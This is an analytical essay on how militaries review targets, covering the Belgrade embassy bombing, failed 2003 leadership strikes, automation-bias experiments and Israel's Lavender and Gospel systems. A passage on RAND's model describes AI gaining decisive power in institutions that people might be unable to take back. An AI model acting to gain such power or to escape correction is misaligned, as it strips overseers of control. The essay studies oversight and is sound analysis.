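Some of Baker's other examples weaken his argument. The Belgrade target went through a slow, heavily staffed process with many opportunities to raise doubts. Lindsay found that targets became harder to question once they were on a PowerPoint slide, and that there were more processes for building up a target than for inspecting it. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed the intended person. Baker blames the speed of the targeting cycle, but the air operations centre had almost 2,000 staff at the time.

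Baker could reasonably reply that hidden judgement is worth keeping even if it misses some errors. The thesis then depends on how often that judgement caught them. It would be strong if records of the older process showed clerks, planners or briefers often stopping targets that the formal checks had passed. If these staff almost never did so, removing their steps would have done very little harm.

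### The case that software improves review

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper's promise that people will always make the final decisions. This promise rules out a strike that no person has approved, and it keeps someone in place who can refuse and is accountable for the choice. But it is compatible with any value of d from zero to 100 per cent.

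Cooper also said the tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. Chatham House, which worries about minimal oversight, agrees that AI could increase awareness of the situation and support better-informed decisions. A reviewer who sees the old file and a new picture side by side can spot a contradiction that would once have required a request to another office. Two minutes with both may be better than an hour with only the file, especially if the reviewer spent most of that hour finding it. One person with several good sources might do better than five who share a bad one, since the number of people can be a poor guide to the number of independent checks, as the embassy case showed.

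Supporters can also accept that reviewers defer to software and still expect fewer mistakes, because better software reduces e. A lower error rate can make up for weaker review. With 1,000 proposals, an error rate of 5 per cent and a d of 90 per cent, five wrong targets get through. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, reviewers can miss half the wrong targets and still let only five through. At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, even a d of 10 per cent lets through fewer than four. Reviewers who accept nearly everything from such a system are behaving sensibly, although they will be poorly prepared to catch errors if its accuracy drops. No one has published Maven's error rate in war, so it is unknown which of these cases is closest.

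The remaining errors may also have little to do with software. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault for the strike on the Iranian school (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

Commanders have their own reasons to want wrong targets rejected. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Hitting the wrong building also wastes a missile, which matters to a force that is short of them. These findings weaken the premise that armed forces reward only output. However, they come from a period when the Pentagon was building up its work on civilian harm, most of which it has since cut.

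Slow review can also lead to deaths. If a check takes an hour, any mobile launcher that drives away within that hour escapes, even if it was correctly identified, and it may then fire at a city or a ship. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired air force general, doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, given the pace and scale of such a war. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Jones and Kinsella quote, goes further and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

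Part of the disagreement is about N. If software lets a headquarters consider ten times as many proposals while e and d stay the same, ten times as many wrong targets get through each day. If the war involves a fixed list of targets, the total number of mistakes stays the same, but they happen sooner, perhaps in a shorter war. The total rises if commanders keep adding targets for as long as the software can find them, even if each decision is slightly better than before.

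## Whether fewer reviewers catch fewer errors

Critics of small targeting cells assume that a headquarters loses a check with every reviewer it cuts. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong targets and misses 40 per cent. If three reviewers work independently, and any one of them can stop a target, a wrong target gets through only when all three miss it:

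**0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent**

Of 50 wrong targets, one reviewer would let through 20, and three reviewers would let through about three. But if each reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the right targets, one reviewer would reject about 48 out of 950, and three would reject about 135.

The multiplication works only if one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more likely, which isn't the case when they all read the same faulty record. Suppose again that the 50 wrong targets are 40 mislabelled vehicles and 10 buildings with outdated records. Each reviewer catches 30 of the vehicles, which is still 60 per cent of the total, but nobody can catch the buildings because the only record is the old one. The last column of the table shows the results if the reviewers also have a second, correct record and catch 75 per cent of the buildings too.

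| Reviewers | Wrong targets approved, old record only | Wrong targets approved, with a second record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | Almost none |

One reviewer with the second record catches as many errors as two without it, and two with it catch far more than ten without it. Adding reviewers helps a lot with the vehicles but not at all with the buildings.

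Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know others will look at the same target, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of extra people. If one careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, three less careful reviewers would together catch fewer only if each one's catch rate fell below about 26 per cent.

### How the Chinese embassy became a target

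The target that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade passed at least five reviews, all of which relied on one officer's estimate of where a building stood. Three senior American officials explained in the summer of 1999 how this happened. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the text of the under secretary of state's presentation to the Chinese government, gives the fullest account of the estimate.

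The CIA wanted to propose as a target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The agency did not normally prepare such proposals alone, and The Independent reported that this was the only target it nominated in the war. The address was Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but none of the officers' three maps showed the directorate.

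An intelligence officer in Washington took a 1997 American map and marked the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, whose addresses the officer knew. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to that street and assumed that its house numbers matched those on the parallel streets. The method works only if the streets share a numbering sequence, have odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence where a street changes its name. Several of these conditions were not met. Soldiers learn the technique to find a rough position in the field, but Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

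The lines led to a building about 300 metres from the directorate (Lindsay gives 440 metres). The map showed an unidentified building at that spot and placed the Chinese embassy in Old Belgrade, which the embassy had left in 1996.

### Five reviews of one estimate

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, gave Congress the agency's side. Three CIA meetings reviewed the proposal, but no one at them presented or questioned the method used to locate the target. The file sent to the military therefore contained no warning that the location was an estimate. Reviewers at European Command, the American headquarters for the region, and on the Joint Staff in Washington took the location as fact.

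European Command did check the coordinates against a database. But an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered that database's information for this same target, so the check compared the estimate with itself. The check could have caught a typing mistake but not a wrong building. Pickering and Tenet called the process circular, much as Lindsay later did.

Staff also looked for protected sites near the target. Every database they consulted listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Pickering said that the target database and the list of sites not to hit were "not independently constructed", so the same outdated entry appeared in both. Satellite pictures showed no flag or seal on the building. Each result seemed to add reassurance, although none of the databases had new information about the embassy.

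Senior officers then considered the target's military value and the likely harm to civilians. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that these officers did not normally question a target's location at this stage, but would have questioned this one if the file had described the method. He said this in hindsight, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a sentence about the method would have helped more than five more approving officers.

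The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list. American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned it. Some CIA and Pentagon employees also knew the address, but nobody asked them because nobody was looking for the embassy. The file should also have gone to reviewers outside the Defense Department, but by mistake it did not.

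### The officer who phoned

According to Tenet, one CIA officer remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the proposed location. Targeting was not his job, and he had heard of the proposal by chance. On 4 May 1999 he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the military task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he left for a training course before passing it on.

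He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the building was on the list for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he told another officer in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. According to Lindsay, they instead asked about collateral damage. Around midnight in Belgrade, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing the three journalists and injuring 20 staff members.

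This officer's case supports having a large staff, because people know things that are in no database, and a bigger staff has more of that knowledge. If one person in 100 knows a particular building, the chance that someone on a staff of 20 knows it is about 18 per cent. For a staff of 200 it is 87 per cent, and for 2,000 it is close to certainty. But the people who know the building also have to see the target and be able to put it on hold. In Belgrade most of them never saw it, and the one who did could only make telephone calls.

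The three official accounts come from a government that had a strong reason to call the bombing an accident, though they also reflect badly on everyone who gave them. The British newspaper The Observer reported that the United States had hit the embassy deliberately because China was helping with Yugoslav military communications. Salon's *A “boneheaded” bombing* (2000) reported that William Arkin, a defence expert who had studied the bombing sites, rejected this and concluded that it was an accident.

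### What one failure in 900 targets can show

Hamre testified that American forces attacked more than 900 targets in the campaign, and that the embassy was the only one that staff had misidentified during preparation. That is a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, which may be partly due to the large staff. But the true rate could be higher, because a mistaken strike on an ordinary office block would have attracted much less attention than one on an embassy. The Pentagon had also not yet established what went wrong in 14 of the 30 cases of unintended damage. Hamre did not report how many wrong targets the reviewers had rejected, so the low rate could be due to good proposals as much as to good reviewing.

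A shortage of staff to maintain the databases, rather than to review targets, contributed to the bombing. Tenet said database upkeep had suffered as the CIA's workforce was "spread thin", and that it was often the first activity to stop when money was short. Staff regarded it as unrewarding work. Pickering added that places to avoid had a lower priority in the databases than military targets, which could endanger American forces. Another person updating addresses would have improved every later review of the target, which another reviewer reading the same wrong address could not have done. The recent cuts to civilian harm teams could do similar damage, because those teams know about the places that targeteers are not looking for.

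### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Marc Garlasco's 50 failed strikes of 2003 also came from a large staff with a shared weakness in its information. Human Rights Watch (2003) published the same count that December and found that the strikes had killed dozens of civilians instead of the leaders they targeted. That count is not fully independent, because Garlasco had left the Pentagon to work for the organisation, but the Air Force's summary of the war also lists 50 missions against leaders.

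Human Rights Watch attributes the failures largely to satellite phones. American intelligence could track the phones through their positioning chips, but the manufacturer said these were accurate only to within a radius of 100 metres. The caller could therefore have been anywhere in an area of 31,400 square metres, more than four football pitches. The method also located the phone rather than the person, and Iraqi leaders may have guessed that the Americans were listening and used the phones to mislead them.

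Analysts did look for a second source, usually a human informant, but a second source adds little if it is as unreliable as the first. The war opened with a strike on a farm in south-eastern Baghdad where an informant had placed Saddam Hussein. The strike did not kill him and caused 15 civilian casualties.

Some strikes may have failed because the leader left shortly before the bombs fell, not because the building was misidentified. But in the cases Human Rights Watch investigated, local people repeatedly said they believed the leader had not been there at all. Four of the strikes killed 42 civilians.

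A Defense Department source told the organisation that Central Command had not properly estimated the civilian harm for all the leadership strikes because staff thought they had no time. For targets planned before the war, staff had made these estimates months ahead, and the investigators found that those strikes mostly did little harm to civilians. The same headquarters handled both kinds of target, so the size of the staff does not explain the difference. It arose partly from haste and partly because fugitive leaders, unlike ministries, move around.

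The staff also failed to learn from the results. If the intelligence had been right even half the time, and every correct location had led to a kill, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Anyone comparing the strikes should have begun to doubt the method well before the fiftieth. But a senior Central Command official described damage assessment as "broken", because it could not keep up with the fighting. Faster targeting needs more people or better tools for damage assessment, since only that work can reveal an error that every reviewer shares.

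### The British-led shifts

The best evidence that slower people prevented harm is still John Fyfe's comparison of shifts at the 2003 air operations centre, in which the British-led shifts had a clean record. According to the summary in Artificial Bureaucracy, Fyfe writes that the British officer in charge stopped the operation from getting ahead of itself many times. He attributes this partly to the "more reserved, conservative personalities" of the British.

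Fyfe was a senior offensive duty officer at the centre during the war, according to the publisher's description of his study at Barnes & Noble, a bookseller. He saw much of this himself and knew how the shifts felt, but he was also judging colleagues. His analysis relied largely on draft lessons from the war, along with interviews, briefings and his own experience.

A record of no incidents is weak evidence without the number of missions it covers, and the summary does not give the number the British led. Suppose that 1 per cent of missions normally went badly wrong. If British officers had led a third of the 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, they would have had a 59 per cent chance of no incidents by luck alone. If they had led half of all 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions, the chance would have been under 2 per cent.

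The tighter British rules of engagement would also have ruled out some risky strikes, no matter how quickly the officers worked. The shifts may have faced different targets, depending on the hour and the stage of the war. The comparison would also need to count targets that escaped while the British deliberated.

Even with these limits, the case shows a kind of check that the embassy bombing does not. The British officers looked at much the same information as the Americans but applied a different standard to it. A different standard would not have exposed a wrong address, but it can stop a strike that is too dangerous to people nearby. It required only a person in charge who was willing to wait, not a larger staff. The corps's cell of 20 has room for such a person, so cutting staff removes this kind of check only if the cautious officer is among those cut or has less power to delay strikes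 afterwards.

### Whether shared software makes up for fewer people

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the Belgrade bombing and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, among the mistakes that militaries make "despite large staffs and rigorous processes". They think software can help, partly because everyone sees the same up-to-date information and no one has to retype it.

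Shared software clearly reduces retyping errors, but the errors that remain are harder to notice. Suppose staff keep five separate copies of a list of 1,000 targets and mistype 1 per cent of the entries in each copy. About 49 targets will have at least one wrong copy, compared with 10 on a single shared list with the same error rate. But a wrong entry in one of the five copies will nearly always disagree with the others, so a person who compares them can find the mistake. Everyone who opens the shared list sees the same wrong entry and has no other copy to check it against.

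Seeing several sources side by side may be a bigger benefit. With the phone book and the military's database on one screen, a single analyst in 1999 could have noticed that they gave different addresses for the embassy. But if the screen had shown only the government's databases, the analyst would have seen several records that agreed because they all repeated the same old entry. The software would need to record where each entry came from so that analysts could tell whether matching records were independent.

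Software could also bring in people from outside the cell. The officer who remembered the directorate's real location could have attached his doubt to the target's entry in the system, where the approving officers would have seen it, instead of trying to reach somebody in Naples. A system with tens of thousands of users could give a cell of 20 some of the knowledge scattered across a much larger staff. But more people would have to see the targets, which secrecy discourages, and approval would have to wait until somebody had answered the doubt.

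How much a headquarters loses by shrinking its staff therefore depends on which posts it cuts. It can probably do without ten people who copy coordinates between spreadsheets. But if it also cuts the person who keeps embassy addresses current, the remaining reviewers are all likely to miss it when an embassy moves.

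## How people respond to machine recommendations in experiments

Reviewers with good records and enough time will still approve wrong targets if they go along with whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong suggestion, for example by confirming the label "launcher" on a picture of a crane. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

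Omission errors are easy to overlook in targeting. An analyst who checks only flagged vehicles makes an omission error whenever the software misses a launcher. The analyst may also assume that a building without a blue no-strike box is not a protected site. In a presentation on automation bias in safety and regulatory review, *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that when a system flags nothing, reviewers treat that as evidence, even when it only reflects what the system cannot detect.

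People can also err in the other direction by rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In a targeting cell, this would raise f, the share of right targets that reviewers reject. Experiments therefore have to count both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they accept.

### Why people check less when the machine is usually right

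Accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and always exposes a mistake. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 25 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, the average rises to nearly 17 hours, and a reviewer who checks suggestions throughout a twelve-hour shift will find no errors on about half of shifts. It is hard to keep checking closely when errors turn up so rarely, particularly with other work waiting.

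Busy people hand over the tasks that a machine seems to do well, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal case, in which users leave technical details to the system and spend more time on questions such as whether an attack is lawful. Offloading becomes automation bias when people rely on the machine more than its accuracy justifies. Expertise does not fully prevent this. Stein reports evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear safety that experts do less independent checking even with very accurate systems, and then become less likely to notice when the automation fails.

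### Simulated decisions to kill

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

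The robot's opinions were random, which participants did not know. It disagreed with them half the time, whoever was right.

| | University experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

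When the robot agreed with them, people almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and gave them no evidence that they were right. A reviewer in a targeting cell could make the same mistake and feel that a target had passed two checks when the second added no information.

The robot's humanlike appearance and speech made little difference. People still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box disagreed with them. This makes the result more relevant to software like Maven, which has no humanlike appearance.

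Participants' switching was more reasonable than these figures make it look. They were unsure of their own answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. When two answers are equally likely at the outset and an independent adviser is more accurate than you are, the best policy is to switch whenever you disagree. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants how often. Participants also used some judgement of their own, reversing wrong answers more often than right ones.

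Participants had nothing to check because the marked picture had disappeared. An imagery analyst can usually reopen the image or ask for a newer one. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real target identification. Their experiments show how readily uncertain people trust an unfamiliar machine, which is a different failing from ignoring contrary evidence on the screen.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

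In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from each aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time.

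People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge of the technology increased. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent, and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always an error.

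In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the answer. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice in these rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians.

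The cadets also took into account how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still being tested. The civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). A good user should respond as the cadets did, provided that the description is true.

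West Point teaches cadets about AI, and this may have helped, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The civilians were nearly guessing, so they had little reason to stick to their answers. They had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

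Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports on an experiment with real and synthetic faces, which suggests that bad AI guidance more easily misleads people who view the technology favorably. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but less inclined to believe that it was more accurate than people. Perhaps only the belief that AI is more accurate makes people easier to mislead.

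The West Point study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which it treats as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse. The figure is based on 1,592 civilian rounds and 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with any AI advice. (Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so 702 civilians would have about 1,560 such rounds and 236 cadets about 524.)

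### Soldiers who distrust the algorithm

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence of aversion. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explaining the system's recommendations reduced it.

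This study had more relevant participants and a more realistic tool than the others, and its result is evidence against the premise that soldiers defer to software. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, it compared recommendations from an AI with recommendations from human analysts, so aversion here seems to mean that soldiers were less willing to back a strike when an AI had proposed it. This caution isn't necessarily good reviewing, because soldiers who reject more of everything an algorithm proposes raise both d and f. Soldiers may also be more careful in front of researchers than at the end of a night shift.

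Australian researchers found something similar in a pilot study that recorded how people behaved in realistic battlefield simulations. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants may not have trusted the decision aid's data at all. This finding is tentative because the study didn't rule out other explanations, and it recommended more controlled experiments to do so.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

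The US Air Force has tested whether machines' suggestions are better than people's. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials began in April 2025 with a two-week event in Las Vegas, where companies and military developers built planning software alongside operators, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

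In the second trial that summer, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to Henley (2025). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and these were about as accurate as people's. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third trial, software planned courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best systems' plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

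These early results come from the organisers and compare the best software with typical human performance. Planning a mission is also a different job from establishing what a building is. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points would give a commander good reason to prefer the software's plans.

The harder question is whether a person who reviews those plans improves them. If rejecting a good plan is as bad as accepting a bad one, review reduces the total number of mistakes only when

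**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

where e is now the share of the software's plans that are bad. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of the bad plans. If 30 per cent are bad, reviewers help as long as they reject fewer than about 39 per cent of the good ones. With f at 5 per cent, the team would make 6.5 mistakes per 100 plans, compared with 30 for the software alone. If only 3 per cent are bad, reviewers have to reject fewer than 2.8 per cent of the good plans to help at all.

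People and software can therefore do better together than either does alone, but this gets harder as the software improves. The formula understates the value of reviewers in targeting, because bombing a clinic is much worse than passing over a barracks. The 97 and 48 per cent figures are for machine plans and human plans separately, so they do not show what a reviewer would have added.

### Accidents with automated systems

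Real accidents reveal causes of automation bias that experiments leave out. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the bias to the user, the system's design and the organisation around it.

Their example of a user problem is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car but requires the driver to stay alert. In the first fatal American crash involving it, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role.

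Airline pilots have far more training, but the design of a cockpit can still lead them to make mistakes. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. So many alerts went off that it was extremely difficult to tell what was happening. Investigators and analysts also worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice for the rare moments when they had to take over. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has nevertheless made flying safer overall.

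The Patriot, an American air defence system, is the closest of their cases to a targeting cell. In 2003 it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, two of which killed three people in total. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. But in some of the incidents the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Maven also has a machine identify targets and a human confirm them, though its users often have more than the few seconds available against an incoming missile.

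The navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to rely more on their own judgement, yet one of those crews shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Crootof blames a misleading aircraft icon, whereas Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. Both accounts could be partly right, since a display can show a wrong label beside correct altitude data. But the case is poor evidence for automation bias alone, because the crew also disregarded accurate information from the machine.

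These cases all come from systems already known to have failed, so they show how training, screens and default settings can encourage deference, but not how often people defer.

### RAND's model of lost human agency

Some effects of relying on software may appear only over years, as an organisation changes who takes part in its decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to have that power.

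The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people or AI systems. It has three ways for people to lose influence. In an invented targeting cell where an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all approve an attack, they would look like this:

| Change in the cell | Who must now agree to an attack |
|---|---|
| None | Analyst, lawyer, commander |
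| Human disenfranchisement: the cell drops the lawyer's approval | Analyst, commander |
| AI enfranchisement: a software score must also pass a threshold | Analyst, lawyer, commander, software |
| Agenda control: software chooses which 50 of 1,000 detections the analyst sees | Analyst, lawyer, commander |

With agenda control, the same people still approve targets, but the software has already removed 950 possible targets from consideration. If some of those 950 mattered, the workflow has a built-in error of omission. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly notes that military software can shape a decision before a person formally authorises force.

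In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to reverse this state if AI systems held the power. The systems would have to agree to give the power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing software from many institutions would be costly. These claims about how institutions behave need evidence beyond the mathematics.

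The model's assumptions don't fit a targeting cell very well. It requires a clear list of who has decision-making power, and it counts a person who approves everything as a full member of a coalition. Military command is also deliberately unequal. A commander who can approve any target against all advice is already a coalition of one, with or without AI, so coalition size is a poor indicator of whether review works.

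Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures come closer to showing whether people really review the AI's recommendations, but a low override rate is as hard to interpret as a low rejection rate.

### What applies to a targeting cell

The experiments' results are more consistent than they appear. People deferred most when they were unsure and had nothing to check, as in the drone task. They deferred much less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, and Israeli soldiers were most sceptical when the likely harm was high. Identifying a vehicle in the open resembles the aircraft task, because an analyst can inspect the vehicle's shape. Judging how an ordinary-looking building is used is more like the drone task, where the symbol had vanished. Reviewers may therefore catch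 many mislabelled vehicles but still accept the software's classifications of buildings.

The exact percentages don't transfer to real targeting work. The drone and aircraft experiments used advice that was wrong about half the time, which is presumably far above the error rate of a system in service. They therefore could not test how attention fades after weeks of correct suggestions. The cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, was also too short to test this. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, criticises earlier research for relying on short encounters and choices between two options.

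Experienced targeteers should recognise more errors than students or members of the public, but they may also trust the software more because they have seen it be right hundreds of times. It is unclear which effect is stronger. People may also be less careful in an experiment than at work because nobody can die, or more careful because researchers are watching.

Participants also had no commander waiting for an answer and no career to protect, so they met the last condition for a real review, freedom to reject the advice, more fully than staff in many headquarters do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would then cause errors even if no individual was biased. The three researchers suggest testing this with teams.

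Another gap is that most of these tasks gave people a single label or recommendation, whereas newer software, such as a language model, can also summarise the evidence and argue for a conclusion. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the true effect of such models on military thinking is still unexplored after several years of army experiments with them.

Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the machine's may matter most. In both the drone and the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer first. A Maven user normally sees the yellow box first and may never form a separate opinion. Stein warns that seeing the machine's answer first gradually changes how reviewers think, in a way they find hard to notice. If so, even the experiments that found the most deference may understate how much a targeting cell relies on its software.

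## Target approval in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who worked on the war in Gaza also saw the computer's recommendation before assessing a target themselves, and several say they did little further checking. Their accounts are the most detailed public evidence of how people check computer-generated targets in a real war, but nearly all the officers are anonymous, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they describe.

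The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza by 10 November. That was more than twice the total for the whole 51-day war of 2014. The army's figure averages about 430 targets a day over 35 days, compared with about 340 a day for US forces in 38 days of war with Iran.

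### The Gospel and Lavender

Two programs helped find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects, while Lavender rates people as suspected militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. In a public explanation last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group.

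The best-known figure for target production comes from a source who spoke to +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli publication, in 2023. In Defence of Marxism's *Mass assassination factory* quotes the source as saying that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine had produced 100 in one day. The figures imply a 730-fold increase, but they compare a slow period with what may have been an unusually productive day. Even a steady 100 a day would have produced only 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the 15,000. The rest must have come from lists drawn up before the war, from other methods or from a higher rate of production. Ynet, summarising a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reports that the existing stock of targets ran low and that the army then used the Gospel to generate hundreds more.

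*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the software of the same name. The investigation, for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, was based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise the score. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and four of the officers put the number of potential targets at about 37,000.

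The two programs were apparently connected. According to The Jerusalem Post, which also summarises the Washington Post's reporting, estimates from Lavender and other algorithms fed into the Gospel, where analysts could query them. Figures for what the Gospel produced may therefore include some of Lavender's output.

### What the officers say they checked

The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of membership, find the address and establish when the commander was there. After 7 October, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender for names.

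About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence on a suspected junior militant or find out why the software had chosen him. The only identity check left was to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day, often by listening to the person's voice. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

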